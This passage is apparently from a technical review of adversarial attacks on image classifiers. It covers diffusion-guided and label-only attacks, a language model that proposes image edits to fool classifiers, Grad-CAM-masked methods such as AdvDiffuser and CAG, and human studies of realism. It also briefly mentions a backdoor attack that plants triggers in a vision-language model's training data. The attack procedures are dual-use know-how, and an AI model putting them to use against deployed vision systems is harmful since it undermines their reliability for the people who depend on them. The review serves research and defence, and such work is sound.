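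Two kinds of guidance strengthen the attack further. *Adaptive-target guidance* finds the wrong class that the target classifier ranks highest at each step and steers the diffusion model towards it. With a budget of about 725 queries, this reduced accuracy to as little as 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4 and features of the wrong class could appear in the image, which might make the wrong label correct. *Target-search guidance* looks for a small change to the encoding of the original prompt. With up to 665 queries in total, it reduced accuracy to 15.4%, and FID was 60.1.

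An attacker who sees only the final label has a harder task. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, and ran it against ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries but rose to 45.2% after 7,200. With more queries, the attack moves its image closer to the original, and so to the very edge of the wrong class. Saving the image as an ordinary file then often changes it enough to restore the correct label.

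Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also use only the classifier's predicted labels. They decode the original latent code and an altered one, then add the difference between the two pictures to the real photograph, so that most of the decoder's flaws cancel out. After 5,000 queries, their images have an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01. These images are much closer to the originals than APA's, but the method searches for the smallest change that works and uses about seven times as many queries as Chen's larger limit allows.

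### Proposing edits in words

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, leave the diffusion process alone and search over instructions to an image editor. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack uses Gemma 4 E4B, a multimodal language model, to propose the edits and FLUX.2, a text-guided editor, to carry them out. It works as follows:

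1. The language model receives the photograph, its label and a record of earlier attempts. It proposes one change of background, one of weather or atmosphere, and one of material or colour.
2. The editor makes each picture, and the attack queries the target for its class scores.
3. If the target gives a wrong answer, the language model compares the picture with the original. The attack succeeds only if the model judges that the main subject is unchanged and the edit plausible.
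4. Otherwise, the attack joins the most promising instruction to the others with "and", keeping each combination that brings the target closer to an error.
5. The record goes back to the language model for another round, up to a limit of 100 queries.

The published query averages cover only successful attacks. The last column below also includes failed attacks, assuming each used all 100 queries.

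| Target | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 24.8 |
| Swin-B | 89.3% | 12.8 | 22.1 |
| DeiT-B | 88.0% | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Vision Mamba-S | 90.9% | 11.2 | 19.3 |
| MambaVision-B | 77.9% | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 8.3 |

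These query counts are very small, even with the failures included. The adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, perhaps partly because both are old designs. Earlier query attacks did much worse on most of the models (the best reached 23.9% on Swin-B), but they mostly make norm-bounded changes and so had far less freedom.

The main doubt is whether the labels are correct, because the same language model proposes the edits and approves the results. An edit that it misclassifies as harmless can pass both times. If an instruction names another ImageNet class, Song, Go and Jung count a prediction of that class as a failed attack. But an instruction can also introduce a class without naming it. For example, an instruction to move a dog to a beach at sunset need not use the word "seashore", which is an ImageNet class. A classifier that then predicts "seashore" has correctly described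 part of the picture. Labels from people would show how often this happens.

The instructions were partly reusable. The group applied those that had worked against Swin-B, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes, and eleven classifiers got an average of 43.4% of the edited pictures wrong. Some of those photographs would have caused errors without any edit, so a better baseline is the 31.1% error rate for instructions from a version of the attack without edit categories or feedback. The difference of about 12 points suggests that the search finds weaknesses shared by a class of pictures, such as a kind of weather in which classifiers often misread a certain animal. A developer could use a list of these instructions more easily than a folder of adversarial images, since each one describes the failure in words.

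### The same attack measured in different papers

Several of these papers use DiffAttack and ACA as baselines, and comparing their results across papers shows how much the figures depend on the test. The table gives Chen's results as error rates, converted from remaining accuracy.

| Measured by | DiffAttack, error or success rate | DiffAttack, FID | ACA, error or success rate | ACA, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
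| Jiang and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 54.4% to 59.5% | not reported |
| Huang and Tang | 45.6% | 48.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 60.6% | 65.4 | 61.4% | 64.8 |
| Song, Go and Jung | 55.8% to 76.3% | 51.9 to 71.8 | 61.6% to 65.0% | 65.2 to 67.5 |

The ranges cover different substitute models, and Huang and Tang's figure is for ResNet-50 alone in a targeted test. Song, Go and Jung include the substitute in their averages, which raises the averages because an attack nearly always works best on the model it was built against. Without Swin-B's own result, the average for images made on Swin-B falls from 58.5% to 55.3% for DiffAttack, from 62.2% to 60.3% for ACA and from 55.9% to 52.6% for the Adversarial Scenario Attack. Jiang and colleagues' averages already exclude the substitute.

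FID varies even more. DiffAttack scored 48.6 in Huang and Tang's test, which is better than the 57.8 that Chen and colleagues obtained for unaltered photographs. The gap must come from the image sets that each group compared, because DiffAttack does not make pictures more realistic than real ones.

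## Experiments that use class activation maps to choose where an image changes

Most of the diffusion attacks in the previous section preserve a picture's content by keeping the whole picture, or its latent code, close to a starting point. An attacker can instead choose which parts may change, for example by protecting a dog and altering the garden behind it. Several attacks locate the object automatically with a class activation map, a heat map of the image regions that most support a classifier's score for a class. The map comes from a classifier, often the one under attack, so it marks the regions that classifier relies on, which may differ from the ones people rely on.

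### From a class score to a mask

The usual method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last one. A feature map is the grid of responses from one filter, and in the last convolutional layer of VGG networks this grid measures 14 × 14.

Let yᶜ be the logit for class c and Aᵏ the feature map of filter k, with Z positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the logit over the whole map:

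$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

A large positive α means that stronger responses from filter k would raise the score for c. The method then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

Suppose there are two filters, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for "dog". At a position where they respond with 2 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Responses of 1 and 0.5 give 0.4, and responses of 0 and 3 give −0.6, which is set to 0. Dividing by the largest total turns the three values into 1, 0.5 and 0, which can serve as a mask. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less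 accurately.

Finally, the program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. In a 224 × 224 photograph, each of the map's 14 × 14 positions covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so the mask cannot follow the outline of an ear or a leg.

Grad-CAM generalises an older method called CAM, which needs a network that averages each feature map and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. In such a network, the score is

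$$S^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives each position's contribution to the score. The gradient of this score with respect to any value in map k is w/Z, so Grad-CAM recovers the same weights up to a constant factor, which rescaling the map removes.

### AdvDiffuser step by step

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, combined Grad-CAM with a diffusion model. Their attack needs white-box access and a labelled photograph:

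1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the true label, using the target classifier, and rescale it into a mask m between 0 and 1. Start the new image as pure noise.
2. Remove a little noise with a diffusion model that receives the true label.
3. Use PGD to raise the target classifier's loss. The result must stay within a small ℓ2 distance of the image from step 2, and the search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
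4. Add noise to the original photograph until it is as noisy as the new image.
5. Blend the two images with the mask.
6. Return to step 2, for a total of 400 rounds on ImageNet or 100 on CIFAR-10.

The limit in step 3 is a fixed fraction of the diffusion model's noise scale, so it shrinks as the picture becomes cleaner. PGD takes at most 25 steps per round on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier often mislabels an image that is still mostly noise, which makes PGD unnecessary, so most of the attack probably happens in the later rounds.

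The blend is

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat x_{t-1},$$

where x^obj is the noised original, x̂ is the attacked image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Leaving the noise aside, take two pixels that both have a value of 0.50 in the original and 0.70 after the attack:

| Pixel | Mask | Blended value |
|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52 |
| In the garden | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.68 |

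The pixel on the dog keeps a tenth of the change and the pixel in the garden keeps nine tenths.

### Small steps with no limit on their total

AdvDiffuser uses PGD with a norm limit in every round, yet its final images are unrestricted. This is because each round centres the allowed region on the current image, which has already changed, instead of on the original photograph as ordinary PGD does.

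A simplified calculation shows how the changes add up. Suppose that each round pushes a pixel by δ in the same direction before the blend. If the pixel was already a distance d from the original, its new distance is (1 − m)(d + δ). Over many rounds this settles at

$$d=\delta\,\frac{1-m}{m}.$$

With a mask of 0.9, the pixel stays within about 0.11δ of the original, and with a mask of 0.1 it can reach 9δ. With a mask of 0, nothing pulls it back, and after 400 rounds it has moved 400δ. The calculation leaves out the shrinking step limit and also the diffusion model's own contribution, which can be large because a small push early in the process can lead the model to complete the picture differently. In areas where the mask is 0, the model starts from noise and only has to produce something that fits the surroundings.

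### Results on faces and photographs

AdvDiffuser can also work without a photograph, in which case the mask is 0 everywhere. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this version on the adversarially trained CelebA classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked with an AC-GAN. They report a success rate of 99.1% for AdvDiffuser and 91.1% for the AC-GAN. AdvDiffuser's images also had a better FID (8.4 against 15.6) and took less time to generate (12.8 seconds each against 23.6).

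The two success rates probably measure different things. In Song's experiment, 91.1% was the share of misclassified images in which people saw the intended class. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe no human labelling, so their 99.1% seems to be the share of images the classifier got wrong. The better FID is firmer evidence of an improvement than the success rates, and several of the AC-GAN's faces were visibly malformed.

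The group compared AdvDiffuser with two versions of the geometry-aware (GA) attack, which had won a 2021 contest, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack, with AdvDiffuser's image measures on the right.

| Target classifier | Best norm-bounded attack, 4/255 | Stronger GA version | AdvDiffuser | LPIPS | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
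| Normally trained network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 20.9 |
| Robust WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 26.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 34.9% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-50 with standard PGD training | 29.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 25.9 |

The gap between 38.1% and 0.5% shows that the robust network's training helps little once the total change has no norm limit. The GA attack was nearly as effective but altered the pictures far more, with LPIPS between 0.24 and 0.34 and SSIM between 0.59 and 0.80. Across a range of strengths for each attack, AdvDiffuser's images were closer to the originals on every measure except ℓ∞ distance, which is consistent with a design that permits large changes to individual pixels.

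An SSIM of 0.97 is surprisingly high for an algorithm that starts from pure noise. If the diffusion model had redrawn large parts of the background, they would rarely have matched the original so well. The masks may have stayed above zero across most of each picture, or the tests may have started from a noised photograph.

Huang and Tang obtained worse figures when they ran AdvDiffuser as a targeted attack on ImageNet, with an LPIPS of 0.137, an SSIM of 0.83 and an FID of 45.4. Aiming for a chosen label may have required larger changes to the images. In their test, AdvDiffuser succeeded 91.4% of the time against the ResNet-50 used to make the images and an average of 45.6% of the time against nine other models.

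#### A table with the wrong caption

Chen, Gao and colleagues also used AdvDiffuser to attack four CIFAR-10 classifiers. The caption of their results table describes the figures as attack success rates, and those for AdvDiffuser are 0.27% against an undefended network and 9.81%, 11.10% and 11.77% against three of the most robust networks then available. If the caption is correct, the attack rarely worked, and it worked least often on the undefended network.

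The numbers make sense if they measure the accuracy that remains under attack. On that reading, the undefended network labels almost no images correctly, and the robust ones still label about a tenth correctly. The GA attack's numbers also fit, at 1.39% on the undefended network and 80% to 83% on the robust ones. They nearly match the table's reference column, which gives accuracy under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

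On this reading, AdvDiffuser succeeded about 88% to 90% of the time against the robust CIFAR-10 networks. That is a strong result, but it is below the "near 100%" in the paper's abstract, which matches only the results for the ImageNet networks and the faces.

### What the mask contributes

The faces made from scratch show that AdvDiffuser does not need a mask to fool a classifier. The mask is meant to preserve the original image, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect. The GA attack lacks both a Grad-CAM mask and a diffusion model, so either difference could explain AdvDiffuser's better LPIPS and SSIM.

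Huang and Tang's ScoreAdv uses the same blend with a different map, Score-CAM. Score-CAM multiplies the photograph by each enlarged feature map, runs the classifier on the result, and gives more weight to feature maps that keep the class score high. Huang and Tang chose it because the gradients Grad-CAM uses can vanish or be unstable. ScoreAdv had slightly better image measures, but the choice of map may have had little to do with that, because the two attacks also guide the diffusion process differently.

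A direct test would run the same attack with three masks: the Grad-CAM mask, its inverse, and a uniform mask with the same average value as the Grad-CAM mask. If the uniform mask worked as well as the Grad-CAM mask, the benefit would come from repeatedly mixing in the original image, not from locating the object. The calculation above makes this plausible, since even a mask value of 0.1 keeps a pixel near its original value over hundreds of rounds.

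Such a test would also need a better measure than SSIM, which averages over the whole picture. SSIM can be high even when a small object has changed beyond recognition, because the background is intact. Measuring similarity separately inside the object's outline, or asking people what the picture shows, would be more informative.

### Whether the map covers what people see

AdvDiffuser's blend preserves the true label only if the classifier's important region contains what people use to recognise the object. Selvaraju and colleagues ran several tests relevant to this assumption.

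"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tests how well its maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 15% of each map's maximum. On ImageNet, VGG-16 chose the wrong label for 30.4% of the images, and the label, the box or both were wrong for 56.5%, a lower rate than with the competing methods. The box was therefore right for about 62% of the images that the network labelled correctly, so an attacker relying on these boxes would often protect the wrong area. The test is somewhat harsh, since a map that highlights only a dog's head can fail it and still cover what people need to see.

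They also checked whether the highest-valued point of the map fell on the named object. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and a competing method scored 60.3%. The score also counts cases where a method correctly produced no strong map for an absent class, so 70.6% is not the share of objects that Grad-CAM located.

Grad-CAM maps matched human attention much less closely. For 1,374 pairs of images and questions, the researchers compared maps from a question-answering model with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give 0. People may look at different places when answering a question than when naming an object, so this figure doesn't apply directly to AdvDiffuser.

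Grad-CAM is also an imperfect guide to which parts of an image the network relies on. A direct test is to cover a patch of the image and measure how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's correlation with this test was 0.254, higher than the alternatives but still low.

The clearest problem arises when a classifier has learned to use the wrong feature. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. In these images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

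If someone ran AdvDiffuser against the biased network, the mask would protect the person's face and leave the clothing freer to change. The altered picture might keep the face but no longer show a nurse. The mask is least reliable on classifiers that depend on irrelevant features, which are the ones most worth testing.

A developer could deliberately make the map misleading. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes training that preserves a model's accuracy while moving its class activation maps to meaningless regions such as the image borders. AdvDiffuser would then preserve the borders and alter the object. One remedy is to take the mask from a separate segmentation network, as ColorFool does, so that the target classifier's mistakes don't affect the mask.

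### Changing the important region instead

Attackers have also used class activation maps to do the opposite, concentrating changes on the object. In *CAG*, Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) reasoned that some defences disturb the background but leave important regions alone, so changes made there should survive. Their attack is norm-bounded because it scales every change to the same fixed ℓ2 norm.

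CAG trains a generator to produce the change in a single pass. The generator receives the photograph, its class activation map, and learned codes for the true class and the chosen wrong class y_t. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(y_t,f(x'))+\beta\,\|\mathrm{CAM}_{\text{true}}(x)-\mathrm{CAM}_{\text{target}}(x')\|_2.$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, is small when the classifier f gives the wrong class a high score on the altered image x′. The other term is small when the evidence for the wrong class appears in the same place as the evidence for the true class did in the original. This second term favors changes on the object but still allows them elsewhere. Phan and colleagues set β to 3 because higher values restricted the attack too much and could lower its success rate.

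On CIFAR-10, CAG's trained generator made 10,000 images in 1.44 seconds, and 97.3% of them fooled a ResNet-18 into giving the chosen label. PGD took almost 13 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. CAG's images transferred to five other networks about 83% of the time, compared with 38% for PGD. Randomly deleting parts of the change during training raised CAG's transfer rate to 89%. On ImageNet, one generator trained against three networks could target any of the 1,000 classes. It succeeded 93.4% of the time on three other networks, although these were closely related to the training networks.

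The evidence that the map makes the attack hard to remove is much weaker. CAG's reasoning should matter most against pixel deflection, a defence that swaps pixels with their neighbours, mainly outside the important region, and then removes noise. The table shows average classification accuracy before and after this defence for CAG and I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD that uses no map.

| Attack and networks | No defence | Pixel deflection |
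|---|---|---|
| CAG, networks used to make the attack | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| I-FGSM, networks used to make the attack | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| CAG, other networks | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| I-FGSM, other networks | 42.2% | 57.3% |

Pixel deflection restored more correct labels for CAG than for I-FGSM in both settings. Accuracy on the other networks was still lower for CAG, but only because its images had fooled those networks much more often before the defence. Randomly resizing and padding CAG's images restored only about three to four percentage points of accuracy. The experiments don't test CAG without the class activation map, so its success could come from the generator and the random deletion.

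Two newer methods also concentrate changes in the important region. *AdvAD* (2025), a diffusion-based attack designed to make imperceptible changes, has an extreme version that uses Grad-CAM to weaken changes outside that region. *CBV* (2026) is a backdoor attack, which plants altered examples in a vision-language model's training data so that the model later misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. The attack restricts changes to a thresholded Grad-CAM mask to make them less conspicuous.

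### Weakening one class and strengthening another

There are two ways to change a classifier's answer, so an attack can succeed whether it protects the object or alters it. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured both ways in existing small-change attacks, all of which limit or penalise a norm of the change.

They divided each image into cells and removed the adversarial change from one cell at a time. If this raised the true class's logit, the change in that cell had been suppressing the true class. If it lowered the wrong class's logit, the change had been promoting the wrong class. With d₀ for the rise and d_t for the fall, the ratio is

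$$r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

The researchers call a cell promotion-dominated if r is above 1 and suppression-dominated if r is below −1. Cells in between both promote and suppress. For example, a cell with d_t = 0.4 and d₀ = 0.1 has r = 2, so it is promotion-dominated. In their examples, suppression tended to occur where the original image's map for the true class had high values, and promotion where the altered image's map for the wrong class had high values.

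Xu and colleagues measured how much the changes overlapped with the class activation maps over 5,000 images. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the change inside the 30% of the map with the highest activation by the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. An even change would score √0.3, or about 0.55, so scores near that are not evidence that the changes are concentrated where activation is high. I-FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel, had the lowest scores, and an attack designed to change only a few groups of pixels had the highest.

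Most of the altered pixels were unnecessary. The group dropped the least influential cells, which together accounted for 30% of the measured effect, and reran the attacks on the rest. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change, the number of altered values on a ResNet fell from 268,117 to 21,103. The attack still succeeded every time, and the ℓ2 norm of the change rose only from 0.697 to 0.727.

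Choosing pixels from the true class's map alone worked badly when an attack had to make a network label a flatworm as a knot. When the researchers allowed changes only in the region the map highlighted for "flatworm", the largest distortion in any cell rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Some of the evidence for "knot" lay outside that region, where the restricted attack could no longer strengthen it. This is only one example, but it weakens the case for putting every change on the object.

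AdvDiffuser's mask imposes roughly the opposite restriction. If the same pattern holds for larger changes, AdvDiffuser should work mainly by adding evidence for another class to the background. That could make the true label questionable, because a background with enough evidence of another object may actually show one.

*TAIGen* (2025) is a diffusion attack that computes a Grad-CAM map for a randomly chosen wrong class and uses that map to guide its changes to the image. It is norm-bounded, with an ℓ∞ limit on the finished image.

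Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a confidence above 0.9999, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still picked out the right animals. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that an attack weakens the true class's map, because a map can become much fainter while its hottest point stays in the same place. Xu and colleagues scaled all the maps for an image by the same maximum, which preserved the differences in strength between them. A mask rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would hide the drop.

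### Attacking the features behind the map

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, used class activation in an attack that does not choose a region at all. They multiplied each feature map by its weight for the predicted class but did not add the maps together. The attack changes pixels to move this whole set of weighted maps, Φ, as far as possible from its original values:

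$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\|\Phi_x-\Phi_{\tilde x}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

With ε = 8/255, this is again a norm-bounded attack. It takes signed gradient steps and clips the result, as PGD does, but needs no correct label because it only compares the image with its earlier self. (The published algorithm starts from the unaltered image, where the distance is zero and the gradient gives no useful direction, so in practice it needs a small random change to get going.)

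The group built the attack to train a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification. The denoiser learns to restore the weighted maps of attacked images to their original values. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a VGG-19 classifier's error rate under AutoAttack, a strong set of norm-bounded attacks, to 11.8%, compared with 30.6% for adversarial training. Against untargeted smooth stAdv-style warps, which the denoiser had not seen in training, the error rate was 18.2%, compared with 21.2% for adversarial training.

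These results are for an attacker who does not know about the denoiser. When Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the denoiser and the classifier, PGD raised the error rate to 95.2%.

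## Human studies and automated measures of realism

An attack's success rate measures how often it fools the classifier but not how the images look to people. Researchers have asked people what an image shows, whether it looks real, and whether someone has altered it.

Whether an image shows the intended subject, whether it looks real and whether it has been altered are separate questions. A photograph of a dog recoloured bright green still shows a dog but does not look real. A portrait from an image generator can look real, and it has not been altered because it never had an original. A photograph altered by neatly removing a lamp post may still look real and show the same subject. A good result on one question is therefore weak evidence on the other two.

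### What the image shows

Whether a classifier made a mistake depends on what the image shows. People can often tell what that is even when the image has obviously been altered. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes and got more than 93% right at every level of difficulty.

The result of a human study depends on how the question is worded. The attack in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second object to the background of a picture, so that it can make many of its changes there and spoil the main subject less. Three annotators per image picked the main subject from four labels, and the majority chose the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. In a third of the images, however, the added object was deliberately chosen from the class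 that the classifier was meant to be fooled into naming. If a picture shows a toy duck with a zebra behind it, people will pick the duck as the main subject, but a classifier that answers "zebra" has still named something in the picture.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes signs designed so that software reads them as a particular road sign and people do not. Its study of 121 participants tested separately whether people mistook the signs for that road sign and whether the signs looked realistic and inconspicuous. One rival attack produced signs containing the word "STOP", and 68% of people took them for stop signs, so software that did the same would have agreed with most viewers.

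People also disagree about how to label generated images. When Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers, all five chose the same label for only a little over 40% to 50% of the images, depending on the dataset. Many of the images used to calculate the group's success rates would therefore not count in Brown and colleagues' contest, which requires unanimity.

### Whether it looks real, and whether someone altered it

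Several early studies showed people an attacked image beside its original and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped images of Xiao and colleagues and the recoloured images of Bhattad and colleagues nearly as often as the originals. They chose Xiao's images 47.0% of the time, with an interval of 45.1% to 49.0%. This interval just excludes the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the warps were probably visible at a glance.

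*SemanticAdv* (2019) reports a similar test of an attack that edits attributes of a face, such as hair colour. People picked its images as the reasonable-looking ones in 39% of trials, against 30% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though Carlini–Wagner makes smaller changes by pixel distance.

In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The participants called 91.5% of untouched photographs original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of images from the group's own attack. For two attacks that add noise-like changes to the pixels, they called 19.2% and 11.5% of the images original.

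Changes within the same norm limit can differ in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were altered flagged 42% of one attack's images at a limit of 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. In another test, people saw a mix of images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from the most visible attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible.

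People may also find an obvious addition to an image unsuspicious. The attack in *SteeringFrames* (2026) puts its changes into a picture frame around a photograph. Fifteen volunteers found these frames less suspicious than images from four earlier attacks, although the study could not rule out that the frames looked slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones.

### How SCOOTER works

Many of these studies were small or brief, or did little to screen participants. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to ask people more rigorously whether images had been altered, and used it to test six attacks with a total of 346 participants. The hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change an image's colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models.

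The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 in a public ranking for pixel changes of up to 4/255. The group chose it so that an attack would have to exceed the usual pixel limits to succeed. They ran every attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the target labelled correctly and with high confidence. Each photograph contained exactly one ImageNet object and had no watermark, filter or other visible edit.

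Each participant rated images from only one attack. A session had four parts:

1. A colour-vision test with five images. One wrong answer excluded the participant.
2. A comprehension check with six pairs, each containing a real image and one that the researchers had edited by hand. Participants had to find the edited image in at least five pairs.
3. The main task, with 50 real photographs and 50 images that had fooled the target. Participants saw them singly in random order and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with 0 for unsure.
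4. Six attention checks, scattered through the main task. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Failing two excluded the participant.

The SCOOTER study invited 599 people and kept the ratings of 346. Participants did not have to name what the images showed, so the study's success rates depend on the assumption that each altered image keeps its original label. That assumption is most doubtful for ACA, whose images the study describes as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

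### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two average ratings are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. If the evidence is weak, the images may look alike, or there may have been too few ratings to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that the averages differ by more than some margin, and it takes strong evidence of a smaller difference to reject that assumption.

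Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. SCOOTER uses a margin of 0.2 and tests two hypotheses separately:

$$D<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad D>0.2.$$

An attack passes only if both null hypotheses are rejected, each with a p-value below 0.05. The analysis also accounts for some participants being harsher than others and for each seeing a different random selection of images.

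A gap of 0.2 is small: it would arise if one altered image in five scored a single step lower than a real one. Fazlija and colleagues chose it by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and recording each group's average rating of the real photographs. For the hue and saturation experiment, that average was usually about 0.92 but ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects how much the averages depend on who takes part. It does not measure how large a gap would matter to an attacker, who might accept a larger one if viewers had no reason to look closely.

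### What people noticed

The bottom row of this table comes from a seventh study, described below.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
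| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Geometry-aware transfer attack | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier far more often than any other attack, but it was also the most visible, often tinting the whole picture. AdvPP was the least visible of the original six attacks but rarely fooled the classifier. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) had introduced AdvPP as an attack whose changes people find difficult to detect, but its gap was still more than five times the margin.

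The ratings of real photographs also depended on which attack was being tested. They averaged about 1.0 in the Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack experiments but only 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment, although all the photographs came from the same collection. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also spent about eight seconds on each image instead of about six. Convincing fakes seem to have made people doubt the real photographs, so the gap between the real and altered images' ratings is a better measure than the altered images' rating alone. The old hue and saturation shift got a better rating than ACA, for example, but ACA has the smaller gap.

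The attacks are still hard to rank, because participants saw only the images that fooled the classifier. AdvPP succeeded on about 240 photographs and Natural Color Fool on more than 2,700. AdvPP may have succeeded only on the photographs that needed the least change.

#### What the p-values prove

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The test rejected D < −0.2 for each one, which means only that people did not rate altered images much higher than real ones. It did not reject D > 0.2 for any of them (p = 1.000 in every case).

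Fazlija and colleagues take these failures as evidence that people can tell the images apart. The conclusion is right, but failing an equivalence test does not establish it. In their seventh study, for example, fifty more people rated 108 images from a geometry-aware attack, which is designed to transfer between models and searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The published p-values imply that the gap had a standard error of about 0.2. A study can pass only if the margin is at least about 1.7 standard errors wide, so this one would have failed even if the two averages had been exactly equal.

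The size of the gaps and the p-values close to 1 are stronger evidence. A one-sided p-value and the p-value for the opposite hypothesis add up to 1. If the p-value for D > 0.2 is 1.000, the p-value for a gap of 0.2 or less is below 0.001, which is strong evidence against a gap that small. In the seventh study the two values were 0.99985 and 0.00015. A p-value of 0.5 would also have failed the equivalence test, but it would not have shown whether the gap was above or below 0.2.

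### Would the edits be as visible on another target?

The robust target may have forced the attacks to make larger edits than usual. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour changes in their images were stronger than in the samples published with the original attacks. They suggest the robust target as one reason; another is that researchers may choose flattering samples. Shaar and colleagues made their images on ordinary classifiers, and people accepted more than half of DiffAttack's images as original, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs. DiffAttack's edits were therefore still noticeable with an easier target. The robust target probably explains some of the size of SCOOTER's gaps, but there would probably be gaps without it.

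Fazlija and colleagues tested images altered by six attacks on four ordinary classifiers (a ResNet-50 and three transformers). They counted how many of the four classifiers each image fooled and compared that number with the image's average human rating. The correlations for the six attacks ranged from −0.16 to 0.08. They conclude that how visible an attack is does not depend on the particular target.

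The test doesn't resolve the objection, because all the images came from attacks on the robust network and the correlations only compare those images with one another. They can't show how subtle the edits would have been if the attack had needed to fool only an ordinary network. The seventh study has a similar problem. Its images came from other source models, but participants saw only the 108 that also fooled the robust network.

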